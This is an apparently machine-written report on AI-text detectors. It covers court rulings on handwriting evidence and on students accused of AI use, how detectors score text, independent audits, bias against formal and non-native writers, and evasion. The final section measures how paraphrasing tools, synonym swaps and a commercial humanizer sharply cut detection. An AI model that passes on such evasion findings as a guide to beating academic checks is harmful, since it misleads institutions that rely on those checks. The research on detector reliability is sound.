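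In *United States v. Fujii* (2000), a federal judge in Illinois excluded handwriting evidence entirely. The questioned documents were hand-printed immigration forms, and the defendant had learned to print English in Japan, where schools teach a very uniform style. The government had not shown that its examiner could tell apart writers taught that way, who might share features that would be distinctive in an American's printing. Detectors of machine-made text may have the same trouble with people who learned English late.

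The most thorough rejection came in *Almeciga v. Center for Investigative Reporting* (2016). Erica Almeciga had appeared in a video about a Mexican drug cartel and said that the producers had broken a promise to hide her identity. The producers presented a release with her signature, which she said was forged. Judge Jed Rakoff applied the *Daubert* factors and concluded that handwriting analysis in general was unlikely to satisfy Rule 702 and that her expert's work did not satisfy it.

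According to Sulner (2018), in *Critical Issues Affecting the Reliability and Admissibility of Handwriting Identification Opinion Evidence*, the worst fault in the expert's work was relying entirely on handwriting samples that Almeciga supplied after the dispute began. Someone who denies signing a document has a reason to sign differently afterwards, so the samples would probably not match even if the disputed signature were genuine. Rakoff also found that Almeciga had signed the release and had tried to deceive the court, which meant that the expert whose opinion he excluded had mistaken a genuine signature for a forgery.

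Sulner, a third-generation document examiner, thinks handwriting comparison is a valuable technical skill when done properly. But he describes judges and lawyers as largely ineffective at keeping out unreliable or exaggerated testimony, and treats *Almeciga* as a welcome exception. Federal appeals courts have mostly upheld the admission of handwriting testimony. In *United States v. Paul* (1999), the trial judge admitted an FBI examiner's opinion and refused to let the defence call Mark Denbeaux, one of the three law professors who had questioned the whole field in 1989. The appeals court approved both decisions. In *United States v. Crisp* (2003), another appeals court relied largely on the long acceptance of handwriting evidence and the defence's chance to cross-examine. One judge dissented because the government had offered little evidence that the method was reliable.

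These rulings can coexist because an appeals court reviews whether the trial judge's decision was reasonable, rather than deciding for itself whether the expert was reliable. Admitting and excluding the same kind of testimony are often both reasonable. A long list of cases admitting handwriting evidence is therefore weak support for its accuracy, especially as each court tends to cite earlier rulings.

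Since the 2022 study, examiners have been able to give judges an error rate. The study did not cover signatures or disguised writing, so the rate would be useful in a case like *Hines* but of little use in one like *Almeciga*.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, won the best-known court victory by a student accused of using AI. Newby is autistic and belonged to a support programme at the university. A tutor from the programme helped him with an essay for a history course in November 2024. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave the essay zero after Turnitin, a service that many universities use to check student work, had given it an AI score of 100%. Newby said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, but that AI had not produced the essay.

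According to *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), Oelze then reported Newby to the university's academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe. Newby sent Lacombe a written denial with results from two other detectors his parents had used, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT. Both gave a 0% chance that AI had written the essay. On 3 December Lacombe notified Newby that he was responsible for a violation and had to attend a plagiarism workshop.

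The next day Oelze emailed Newby in some surprise. He had expected Lacombe's office to examine the case and decide for itself, but its system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they objected a second time. He advised Newby to reply that he disagreed and that AI had not written the essay. Newby appealed. Lacombe refused two days later, saying that a group of faculty had reviewed the evidence and found that it met their standards.

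Newby asked a state trial court to annul the decision, and on 28 January 2026 Justice Randy Sue Marber did so. She held that Oelze's email undermined the accusation and left the finding without a valid basis. She also found that Adelphi had broken its own rules in three ways:

- It had not given Newby the chance to consult an adviser of his choice.
- Lacombe had not considered the results from the other two detectors.
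- Lacombe had decided both the original case and the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

Marber ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record, but did not grant his request for the return of his tuition fees.

She made no finding about how accurate Turnitin is. Her opinion contains no error rates or expert evidence, and she did not forbid universities to rely on detectors. If anything, she treated detector scores as evidence that deserves attention, since she faulted Lacombe for ignoring two of them. A panel that follows her ruling would have to consider such scores, but the ruling does not explain how to weigh them. Nothing suggests that Newby's parents withheld unfavourable results from other detectors, but a student could easily do so, which would be a version of Bertillon's mistake, and a panel would need to ask what other tests were run.

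The ruling's reliance on the email is also open to argument. Oelze was plainly unhappy with the process, but he did not quite say he had changed his mind about the essay. When he suggested that Newby tell Lacombe that AI had not written it, he may have been stating his own view or just helping Newby make his case. The procedural faults are much clearer, and would have been faults no matter how accurate the detector was.

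### Yang, Rignol and the other student cases

Haishan Yang lost a case with higher stakes. In August 2024, as a third-year doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, he took a preliminary exam. Faculty thought his answers showed signs of AI use, and the university expelled him. *UMN Expels Student for AI Use, Yet Faculty Practices Go Unchecked* (2025), a sympathetic opinion piece in Minding the Campus, claims that the hearing relied heavily on the detector GPTZero.

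According to TechSpot, other evidence against Yang came from homework he had submitted a year before the exam, which contained what looked like an instruction to a chatbot: "make it more casual, like a foreign student write but no ai". Yang said he had used AI only to check his English, and the university gave him a warning. That text is far better evidence of how he wrote the homework than a detector's score would be, but it is only indirect evidence about the exam.

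Yang sued in both state and federal court. In October 2025 a federal judge dismissed the federal case, finding that he had received detailed notice, an advocate, an appeal and a full opportunity to present evidence, as LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* reports. The judge also thought his procedural claims were premature because he had not yet used every remedy under Minnesota law. The dismissal was without prejudice, so he could sue again. On 2 February 2026, five days after Newby won, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion, finding that substantial evidence supported the university's decision (Brown, 2026, *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*).

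In *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, the law firm Steptoe presents the federal ruling against Yang as a counterexample to *Newby*. The two judges asked similar questions about notice, evidence and appeals, but Adelphi failed on several of them and Minnesota passed.

No court has yet ruled on the merits of Thierry Rignol's case against Yale. Rignol, a French student on Yale's executive MBA programme, sued in early 2025, at first anonymously, after GPTZero flagged his final exam. Crowell's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia* summarises his complaint, which alleges that Yale pressed him to confess, gave him a failing grade and suspended him without proper notice or a chance to defend himself, and discriminated against him. In May 2025 the judge refused to order temporary relief, and the case was still pending in mid-2026.

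That last date comes from GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), which follows American lawsuits by accused students. GradPilot sells help with student essays, including an AI check, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The table shows what the tracker reported around the end of June 2026.

| Case | Basis of the accusation | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newby v. Adelphi | Turnitin score of 100% | Student won |
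| Yang v. University of Minnesota | GPTZero and faculty judgement | Student lost in state and federal court |
| Harris v. Hingham | Teacher's judgement | Temporary relief refused; final outcome unconfirmed |
| Rignol v. Yale | GPTZero | Temporary relief refused; pending |
| Doe v. University of Michigan | Instructor's judgement | Temporary relief refused; pending |
| Kato v. Palo Alto | Turnitin score of 76% | Pending |

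The school in *Harris* had unusually good evidence. A Massachusetts high-school student had submitted a history project that cited nonexistent books. Its revision history showed that he had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while most of his classmates had spent seven to nine hours. A judge can assess this kind of evidence about how someone produced a particular piece of work without knowing anything about language models.

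The accusation against the Michigan student seems much weaker, at least as she describes it. She alleges that her instructor gave her own outline to a chatbot and treated the resemblance between its essay and hers as proof. Two essays from the same outline will resemble each other whoever writes them, so the likelihood ratio of the resemblance is probably close to 1, unless the essays also share wording that the outline does not explain.

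In *Kato*, a father alleges that when his son's teacher used Turnitin, it flagged boys far more often than girls, and that the school also ran a handwritten version of his son's essay through the software. Unequal flag rates would not prove that the detector was biased, because the boys might have used AI more. Determining whether they did would require knowing which students used AI, which is the fact in dispute.

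### Trial evidence and campus discipline

None of these decisions settles whether a detector's output meets Rule 702. A judge would have to rule on that if a party offered the output as expert evidence at trial, but these students were challenging decisions that schools and universities had already made. GradPilot also found no ruling that a detector was itself invalid.

The nearest thing to an official finding about a detector's accuracy came from a consumer protection case. The Federal Trade Commission accused Workado of advertising its detector as 98% accurate when, according to GradPilot, it was right only about 53% of the time. A final order in August 2025 barred the unsupported claims. The case concerned one company's advertising and didn't settle how courts would treat results from a better detector.

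A party who wanted to use a detector at a federal trial would have to show that it was reliable for the text in question. Error rates for other kinds of writing, or for an earlier version of the software, would not be enough. The other side could question the expert, ask for the data and call its own witnesses. A company that keeps its method secret might find it hard to meet these requirements.

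A campus panel can act on much less than a court can, because the rules of evidence do not bind it. It may accept a printed score without anyone there to explain where it came from. Adelphi's code requires a preponderance of the relevant information, meaning that the violation must be more likely than not. Civil courts use the same standard, but only after a judge has had the chance to exclude unreliable evidence. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

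The preponderance standard is easy to meet with a detector. A flag from the imaginary detector described earlier, with its likelihood ratio of 19, makes machine authorship more likely than not whenever more than 5% of the essays are machine-made. If the true share were 6%, a panel could find against every flagged student, comply with its standard, and be wrong in about 45% of cases. Where rewriting has cut the ratio to 4, more than 20% of the essays would have to be machine-made for a flag to meet the standard. A panel can hardly apply the standard properly without some idea of both the likelihood ratio and the share of machine-made essays. Even then, it would have established only that a machine wrote the text, not that the student broke a rule.

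When a student challenges a misconduct finding in court, the judge reviews the university's decision rather than retrying the accusation. Marber asked whether Adelphi, a private university, had acted rationally and substantially followed its own rules. The court in Yang's state case asked whether the finding was supported by substantial evidence, meaning evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. Public universities must also meet the constitutional requirement of due process, and Yang's federal judge found that Minnesota had done so. Under any of these tests, a judge can uphold a finding while doubting that it was correct.

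A university panel may assume that the university checked the detection software before buying it, and the judge reviews the panel's procedure, so a detector can help to end a student's degree without anyone having examined its error rate. Handwriting examiners also faced little scrutiny before *Daubert*, but opposing lawyers could at least cross-examine them in front of a jury.

### Proposed rules for machine evidence

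The federal rules committee has drafted two relevant changes. One, proposed Rule 707, would cover machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702, the standard for expert testimony, if the same conclusion would have to meet it coming from a person. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. A party could not avoid Rule 702 by submitting a detector's report without calling an expert to defend it. The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the normal timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027, so it does not bind any court today.

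The other draft would have added a procedure to Rule 901 for evidence that AI may have fabricated. An opponent would first have had to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that AI had fabricated the item. The party offering the item would then have had to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a stricter requirement than the present one. The committee was thinking mainly of deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings and images made with AI. It had seen few disputes over them in court, so it kept the draft in reserve in case such disputes became common.

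If the committee revives that draft, judges will have to decide whether a detector's score is enough to support such a finding. If they decide it is, a party could challenge a genuine letter or email just by pasting it into a free website. Neither change would apply to a university hearing.

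## Benchmarks: how AI-text detectors perform on unaltered text

A judge applying *Daubert* to an AI-text detector would ask for its error rate. In independent tests, the best commercial detectors now have very low error rates, at least when a well-known model wrote the whole text from a simple prompt and nobody changed it afterwards. Error rates can rise sharply with unfamiliar models, genres and languages, partly because of how detectors work.

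### Scores based on predictability

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. To calculate perplexity, a detector runs a text through a model and notes the probability of each word that actually came next:

**perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ T) × the sum of ln P(word))**

Here T is the number of words, and P(word) is the probability of each word given the words before it. The following example uses invented probabilities for the words after "Thank" in "Thank you for your help".

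| Word | Probability | Surprise (−ln P) |
|---|---|---|
| you | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| for | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| your | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| help | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Average | | 0.75 |

The perplexity is e^0.75, or about 2.1, so the model's uncertainty at each word was roughly that of a choice between two equally likely words. If the phrase ended in "lemons", a word with a probability of 0.0001, the average surprise would be 2.7 and the perplexity about 15.

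Models mostly choose words they rate as probable, so their output tends to have low perplexity, as Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024) explain in the survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text*. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of answers to a set of questions. The median was 44 for people's answers and 11 for ChatGPT's. Some detectors also measure how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence, often called burstiness, because people tend to mix predictable sentences with surprising ones. GPTZero uses both measures, according to the research group Epoch AI.

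Perplexity can be misleading because the detector calculates it from the text without the prompt. If someone asks a model for a thank-you note to a lemon grower, the word "lemons" is predictable given the prompt but surprising without it.

Binoculars, a method that Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, deals with this by comparing two closely related models:

**Binoculars score = average surprise at the actual words ÷ average surprise at the other model's predictions**

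The denominator measures how hard the next word was to predict at each point. Suppose two passages both have an average surprise of 2.7, and so a perplexity of about 15. If the other model's predictions average 3.6 in the first passage, that passage scores 2.7/3.6, or 0.75, and its wording is more predictable than the subject required. If they average 2.5 in the second, that passage scores 1.08. Low scores suggest a machine, so Binoculars would treat the two passages differently.

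### Classifiers trained on examples

Pangram, Originality.ai and Turnitin use trained classifiers. Their developers collect many texts labelled as human or machine-made and adjust a neural network until its scores separate the two. Epoch AI reports that Pangram does not use perplexity. Pangram's developers repeatedly search human writing for texts it wrongly flags and retrain it on them.

A classifier can pick up signs that nobody thought to measure, but it can also learn accidents of its training collection. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) built simple classifiers from about 30 measurable features of a text so that they could see which ones mattered. The classifier trained on the COLING collection had largely learned to recognize layout, and its most influential feature was the number of paragraphs. The human texts it cleared had a median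 of 17 paragraphs, while the machine texts it caught had a median of one. It also wrongly flagged many human texts, which had a median of one paragraph too.

### Why overall accuracy can mislead

The same classifier had a respectable F1 score but was useless as a detector. It caught 6,141 of 6,280 machine texts but also wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human ones, a false-positive rate of 74%. A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, meaning that machine texts were only 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as human ones. Its F1 score was about 0.81 out of 1. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are right, and takes no account of how many human texts a detector correctly clears.

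Plain accuracy has a different fault, which is that it depends on what share of the texts is machine-made. If 1% of essays are machine-made, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

Researchers often report AUROC instead, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on the mix of human and machine text, but it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no university would accept. In tests on Kazakh, Ozaman (2026, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*) found that one version of Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.93 but caught only half of the machine text from four widely used models when the threshold allowed about 1% false positives.

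Reporting the detection rate at a fixed 1% false-positive rate avoids these problems. It shows how much machine text a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of human text. The 1% is still an estimate. Ozaman set thresholds on 391 human passages and calculated that the actual false-positive rate at such a threshold could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.6%.

### Independent audits of commercial detectors

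*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram claims 99.98% accuracy on machine-made text and that GPTZero claims a 0.08% false-positive rate. Two outside audits come fairly close to supporting these claims.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and on counterparts of similar length and content written by four models. Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026. Its sample had 495 passages written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and 297 passages that newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) wrote from short prompts.

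| Audit | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0 of 1,992 | 1.3–2.7%, depending on the model |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
| | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |

The figures from Jabarian and Imas use a fixed threshold of 0.5. Their headline results look better still, but they chose a separate threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages they then tested, which inflates every detector's results. GPTZero objects that they read the wrong output from its software, and says that its own corrected analysis puts it ahead of Pangram.

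In a smaller check, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and on text from recent models, and neither detector misclassified any of it.

Pangram flagged none of 1,992 human texts, but its true false-positive rate could still be about 0.15%. At that rate, if 1% of texts were machine-made and Pangram detected 98% of them, about 87% of its flags would be correct, compared with 16% for the hypothetical detector with a 5% false-positive rate.

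Originality.ai's results are harder to interpret. In the 2025 audit it rarely flagged human writing but missed a great deal of machine text. In the 2026 audit it missed little machine text but often flagged human writing, and 16 of its 19 false positives were in fiction. Changes in the software may not explain the difference, because the audits used different texts and Epoch AI relied on the detector's own verdict instead of a fixed threshold. Still, a buyer who relied on the 2025 false-positive rate would have badly underestimated how often the detector flagged human-written fiction in 2026.

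Detection rates also depend on the prompt. When Epoch AI gave the models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, the three detectors missed 10% to 18% of these pieces overall, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

None of these audits tested Turnitin, whose score was the basis of the accusation against Orion Newby. Turnitin puts its own false-positive rate below 1% for whole documents and below 4% for single sentences, according to Pudasaini and colleagues. The audits also give no separate results for student essays, where detectors' errors matter most to universities.

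### When the collection changes

Researchers' own detectors do much worse than the leading commercial ones on text from outside their training data. Baidya and colleagues trained detectors on one collection of questions and answers and tested them on another. The collections were HC3, which pairs people's answers with ChatGPT's, and ELI5, which pairs answers from Reddit with those of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The researchers matched answer lengths because a detector could otherwise score well just by flagging long answers. The table gives AUROC.

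| Detector | Trained and tested on HC3 | Trained on HC3, tested on ELI5 | Trained on ELI5, tested on HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a language model retrained as a classifier | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.966 |
| DeBERTa, another such model | 0.991 | 0.876 | 0.889 |
| Random forest using 22 measures of style | 0.977 | 0.783 | 0.634 |

Baidya and colleagues write that every kind of detector lost 5 to 30 points, but RoBERTa's AUROC fell by only about three. That small drop understates how much worse RoBERTa performed. When it moved from HC3 to ELI5, its accuracy at the default threshold fell from 97% to 80%. It still caught almost all the machine text, so it must have wrongly flagged about 40% of the human answers. RoBERTa could still rank the texts, but the default threshold was wrong for ELI5.

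The paper treats this as a change of domain, but 69% of the HC3 questions came from the same Reddit forum as ELI5. Something other than genre must explain much of the drop, perhaps incidental differences in how each dataset's compilers gathered and formatted the answers.

Pudasaini and colleagues tested a larger change of genre. One of their classifiers, trained on essays, news and fiction, had an F1 score of 97 out of 100 on other text from the same collection. It scored 67 on COLING, a collection that includes Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts and scientific papers. Classifiers trained on COLING did about as well on the first collection as on COLING itself, so varied training material may help.

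### When the model changes

Developers can train a detector only on text from models that already exist. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested how much this matters. The researchers took 4,000 abstracts published in a scientific journal before ChatGPT and had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite them. The versions dated from June 2023 to August 2026.

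Every detector was set to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on text from the version being tested caught nearly all of its rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions still caught more than 85% for 18 of the 20 versions that could be tested this way. The exceptions were GPT-5, for which detection fell to 27%, and Muse-Glimmer, the first open model in a new family from Meta, for which it fell to 3.8%.

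The more the word frequencies of two versions differed, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their predecessors. Detectors trained on newer models also failed on older ones. Those trained on three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A developer who retrains a detector only on the latest models could therefore make it miss text from older ones, which people may still be using.

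Retraining on every version did not fully solve the problem either. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each version, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught almost all the machine text but also flagged 12% of the human abstracts. (If the detectors' errors had been independent, the figure would have been 21%.) A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged under 1% of human abstracts but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites, although its training data included examples of them.

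Pangram, a commercial detector, showed the same pattern. It wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. A university that monitored only false positives would not have noticed the misses. The rewrites were, however, a harder test than the audits' passages, because the model was restating a scientist's abstract rather than composing its own.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

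The best-known evidence that detectors wrongly flag some groups of writers more than others comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). On average, the seven detectors tested wrongly flagged 61.3% of 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. The usual explanation is that people with a smaller vocabulary choose more common words, which a language model can easily predict, so their writing has low perplexity.

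That finding applies to detectors from early 2023, and later studies have reached different conclusions about whether the bias persists. Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on essays from a large writing examination and found no bias against non-native speakers, probably in part because the training material included essays by many such writers. Ozaman cites one 2026 study that found a penalty for non-native writers and another, on Czech, that found no systematic bias.

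Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, argues that people who write polished, conventional prose, including native speakers, are most at risk of being wrongly flagged. Smirnov trained a detector that, at its default threshold, flagged 70% of formal essays by native-speaking students and 34% of articles from the *New York Times*. Even at a threshold that flagged only 1% of the human writing used for calibration, it flagged 40% of the essays.

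Smirnov then changed texts to see what the detector was responding to. Correcting the grammar of non-native speakers' essays raised their scores by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times as much as correcting native speakers' essays. Making a model choose less likely words lowered the scores, and 86 of 100 machine texts that the detector had caught then passed as human. The detector evidently responded to how typical the prose was, whether a person or a machine had written it. This may help explain why the studies of non-native writers disagree, since simple vocabulary makes their prose more predictable but grammatical mistakes make it less so.

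The error arises because perplexity covers only one part of the likelihood ratio. Low perplexity shows that a machine would be likely to write a text, but detection also depends on how likely a careful person would be to write it. Binoculars partly corrects for this. A formal human text looked more machine-like than an informal one 68% of the time on raw perplexity, but 45% of the time on the Binoculars score, where 50% would mean no bias either way.

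Smirnov also argues that the bias is structural. The detector could catch 90% of the output of models absent from its training data only by also flagging 69% of formal human writing from outside that data. None of the attempted fixes removed the bias while preserving detection of unfamiliar models, and the 56 existing detectors in a wider comparison showed the same trade-off.

The claim seems too strong for commercial detectors, since Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 passages by professional writers in Epoch AI's audit. Smirnov accepts that training on formal human writing can help, and vendors can afford to collect plenty of it. But Pangram's failure on Muse-Glimmer, an unfamiliar model, fits the trade-off well, because it produced very few false positives but missed most of the machine text.

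### Tests on Kazakh

Ozaman tested five free, public, English-trained detectors on Kazakh text that was online before ChatGPT. The table shows the results at the detectors' default thresholds.

| Detector | All human passages flagged | Student reports and essays flagged | Machine text caught (four common models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMR | 81% | 70% | 52% |
| Desklib | 59% | 80% | 69% |
| Fakespot | 26% | 33% | 35% |
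| OpenAI (2019) | 12% | 23% | 20% |
| HC3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

TMR flagged human writing more often than machine writing, so a flag from it was evidence that a person had written the text. HC3 had a false-positive rate of zero only because it never flagged anything. If 5% of submissions were machine-made, 93% of Fakespot's flags would fall on human writing. Changing the thresholds did not help, since none of the five detectors could catch more than 1.3% of machine text at a false-positive rate of about 1%.

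Ozaman, a native speaker, checked a random sample of 52 human passages and found only 33 sound. Others were cut off or read like machine translation. But TMR also flagged 28 of the 33 sound passages.

A detector that Ozaman trained on Kazakh did far better. At its default threshold it flagged 7.6% of human passages, and 24% when the passages were cut to 50 words, partly because the machine texts in its training material were shorter than the human ones. After Ozaman reset the threshold using other Kazakh writing, the detector flagged 0.8% of full-length human passages and caught 99% of the text from models it had learned from, but only 47% of the text from KazLLM, a model built in Kazakhstan. When software converted the machine text from Cyrillic to the country's new Latin alphabet, the detector caught none of it until Ozaman added a step to convert it back.

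The tests did not include commercial detectors. Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and Turnitin do not list Kazakh as a supported language. However, a vendor that Kazakh universities use advertises detection in Kazakh with false positives "reduced to 1%". The public detectors' results are a good reason to ask that vendor for evidence.

### Texts with more than one author

Most benchmarks contain only texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. Fraser and colleagues describe cases in between, such as translation, polishing and drafts that a person edits, and note that detection generally gets harder as people contribute more. Ozaman tested a few such cases with the retrained Kazakh detector. It flagged 83% of passages in which a model had continued about 50 words by a person, but only 8% of human passages that a model had polished. Whether these figures count as detection rates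 or false-positive rates depends on which of these texts a detector should flag.

Some commercial detectors offer a "mixed" verdict for these texts, but *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found that Pangram's false-positive rate was much higher when mixed verdicts counted as flags.

Detectors that agree on benchmarks also give conflicting results on real documents whose origin nobody has recorded. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. The two detectors gave different labels to 118 of the 1,000 articles, and in 108 of those cases Pangram's label was AI and GPTZero's was human. Two detectors that each mislabelled only 1% or 2% of these articles could not have differed so often. Journalists may have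 written many of the articles with a model's help or edited them afterwards, but the researchers had no record of how anyone wrote them, so they could not tell which detector was right.

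## Evasion experiments: what rewriting does to AI-text detectors

Pangram and GPTZero caught nearly all the unaltered machine text in Epoch AI's audit, but a student who expects a detector has a reason to alter the text first. Researchers have measured how much detection falls when software rewrites machine text and, more recently, how detectors classify human text after similar changes. The results vary greatly with the rewriting tool and the detector.

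### Paraphrasing in 2023

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built a paraphrasing model called DIPPER and trained it on different English translations of the same foreign novels. They used DIPPER to reword each passage from three language models once, and set every detector to flag 1% of human text. DetectGPT, a detector based on word probabilities, caught 70.3% of the GPT-2 passages before rewording and 4.6% after. A separate program scored 94% of these rewrites as at least as close in meaning to the original as a typical human paraphrase.

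OpenAI's classifier and GPTZero had lower detection rates to begin with. On the same passages, paraphrasing reduced the classifier's rate from 21.6% to 14.8% and GPTZero's from 13.9% to 1.2%. DetectGPT caught no text from the newer GPT-3.5 at that threshold, even before DIPPER paraphrased it.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, paraphrased machine-written text up to five times in a row. One of OpenAI's trained detectors caught all of the text before paraphrasing and 60% after. The AUROC of detectors based on word probabilities fell from 0.965 to 0.252, which is worse than chance, so they usually scored human writing as more machine-like than the paraphrased text. Repeated paraphrasing also made watermarks and searches of a model's stored output less effective for detection.

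Rewriting degraded the text somewhat. Human raters gave 70% of DIPPER's rewrites at least four points out of five for preserving content, but only 61% of those from the fifth round. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that when a search for stored text with the same meaning fails after five rounds, the search may have missed a match or the paraphraser may have changed the meaning.

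A single pass through DIPPER now lowers detection rates much less than it used to. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested nine freely available detectors on text from 11 models. Paraphrasing with DIPPER cut Binoculars' detection rate only from 74% to 68%, and its AUROC rose, apparently because DIPPER leaves a recognisable style. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut Binoculars' detection rate to 30% but affected trained classifiers much less.

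### Is rewritten human text machine-made?

People also ask models to improve drafts they have written themselves. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, compared this with ordinary machine writing. They collected 1,800 human texts, split equally between news articles, short stories and web pages, and used four small open models to make three further versions of each:

- a new text by the model on the same topic
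- the model's rewrite of that new text
- the model's rewrite of the human original

They then tested five detectors, with thresholds that flagged 1% of the human originals. Two flagged under 3% of the texts in every version. The table shows the share of texts that the other three flagged.

| Detector | Written by a model | Written and rewritten by a model | Written by a person, rewritten by a model |
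|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, a successor to DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphraser | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

Perrone and Romano describe the difference between 93.5% and 15.1% as a loss of detection. The 15.1% can also be seen as an increase in flags on human work, since Binoculars flagged 1% of the human texts before a model reworded them.

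Whether the 84.9% of texts that Binoculars did not flag count as errors depends on the university's rule. If it bans all machine wording, they are misses. If it lets students use a model to polish their own prose, they are correct results, and the 15.1% that were flagged are false positives. If a student had a model reword somebody else's article, the offence is plagiarism, which detectors of machine wording are not designed to find.

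Given nearly the same instructions, the models changed human texts much more than their own. On a scale from 0 (no words changed) to 1 (all words changed), the average was 0.60 for human texts and 0.35 for machine texts. The experiment therefore does not show that human origin alone made the rewritten human texts harder to detect.

Commercial detectors may classify rewritten human text differently. In *IDEALENS*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram 4 on the same collection, and it flagged 53% of the rewritten human texts and 99.9% of both kinds of machine text. A university that switched from Binoculars to Pangram would therefore enforce a stricter rule on AI polishing, perhaps without realising it.

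Rajendhran and colleagues also built a detector, IdeaLens, to tell whether a text's ideas came from a person or a machine, regardless of which one wrote the words. They cite a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, which Pangram labelled 100% AI-generated in August 2026. Druckenmiller readily admitted using AI, and the editor defended the piece as his genuine opinion.

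IdeaLens first uses a language model to reduce a text to an outline of its claims, events and arguments. The researchers trained IdeaLens on outlines of about 840,000 web documents that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled as wholly human or wholly machine-made. They reworded these outlines to remove the original phrasing, so IdeaLens had to learn mainly from the content.

In another experiment, models wrote documents from increasingly detailed human plans. IdeaLens flagged 95% of the documents when the model received only a topic, but 7% when it received a full human outline. Pangram 4 flagged 92% of the documents written from full outlines. In the reverse experiment, 17 people wrote 50 stories from outlines of machine-written stories. IdeaLens flagged 34 of them and Pangram 4 flagged four. Someone who writes up a machine's plan in their own words can therefore get past a detector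 that relies on wording, such as Pangram 4, without using a humanizer.

IdeaLens is not ready to settle accusations of AI use. The 50 stories are its only test on machine-generated ideas in human-written prose. It also detected only 51% to 79% of stories by four newer models, compared with 97% of stories by older models.

### Polished and humanized abstracts

Karr and colleagues tested both editing and evasion on the same material in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They collected 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–2015 and half from 2023–2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made three versions of each: one polished from the abstract alone, one polished with the article for reference, and one written from scratch using the article. A commercial humanizer, Undetectable AI, then rewrote all the abstracts,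 including the originals. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero scored the texts before and after this rewriting, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Share flagged | Pangram, 2013–2015 | GPTZero, 2013–2015 | Pangram, 2023–2025 | GPTZero, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published abstract | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Polished from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Written afresh from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |
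| All three machine versions, humanized | 1.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% |

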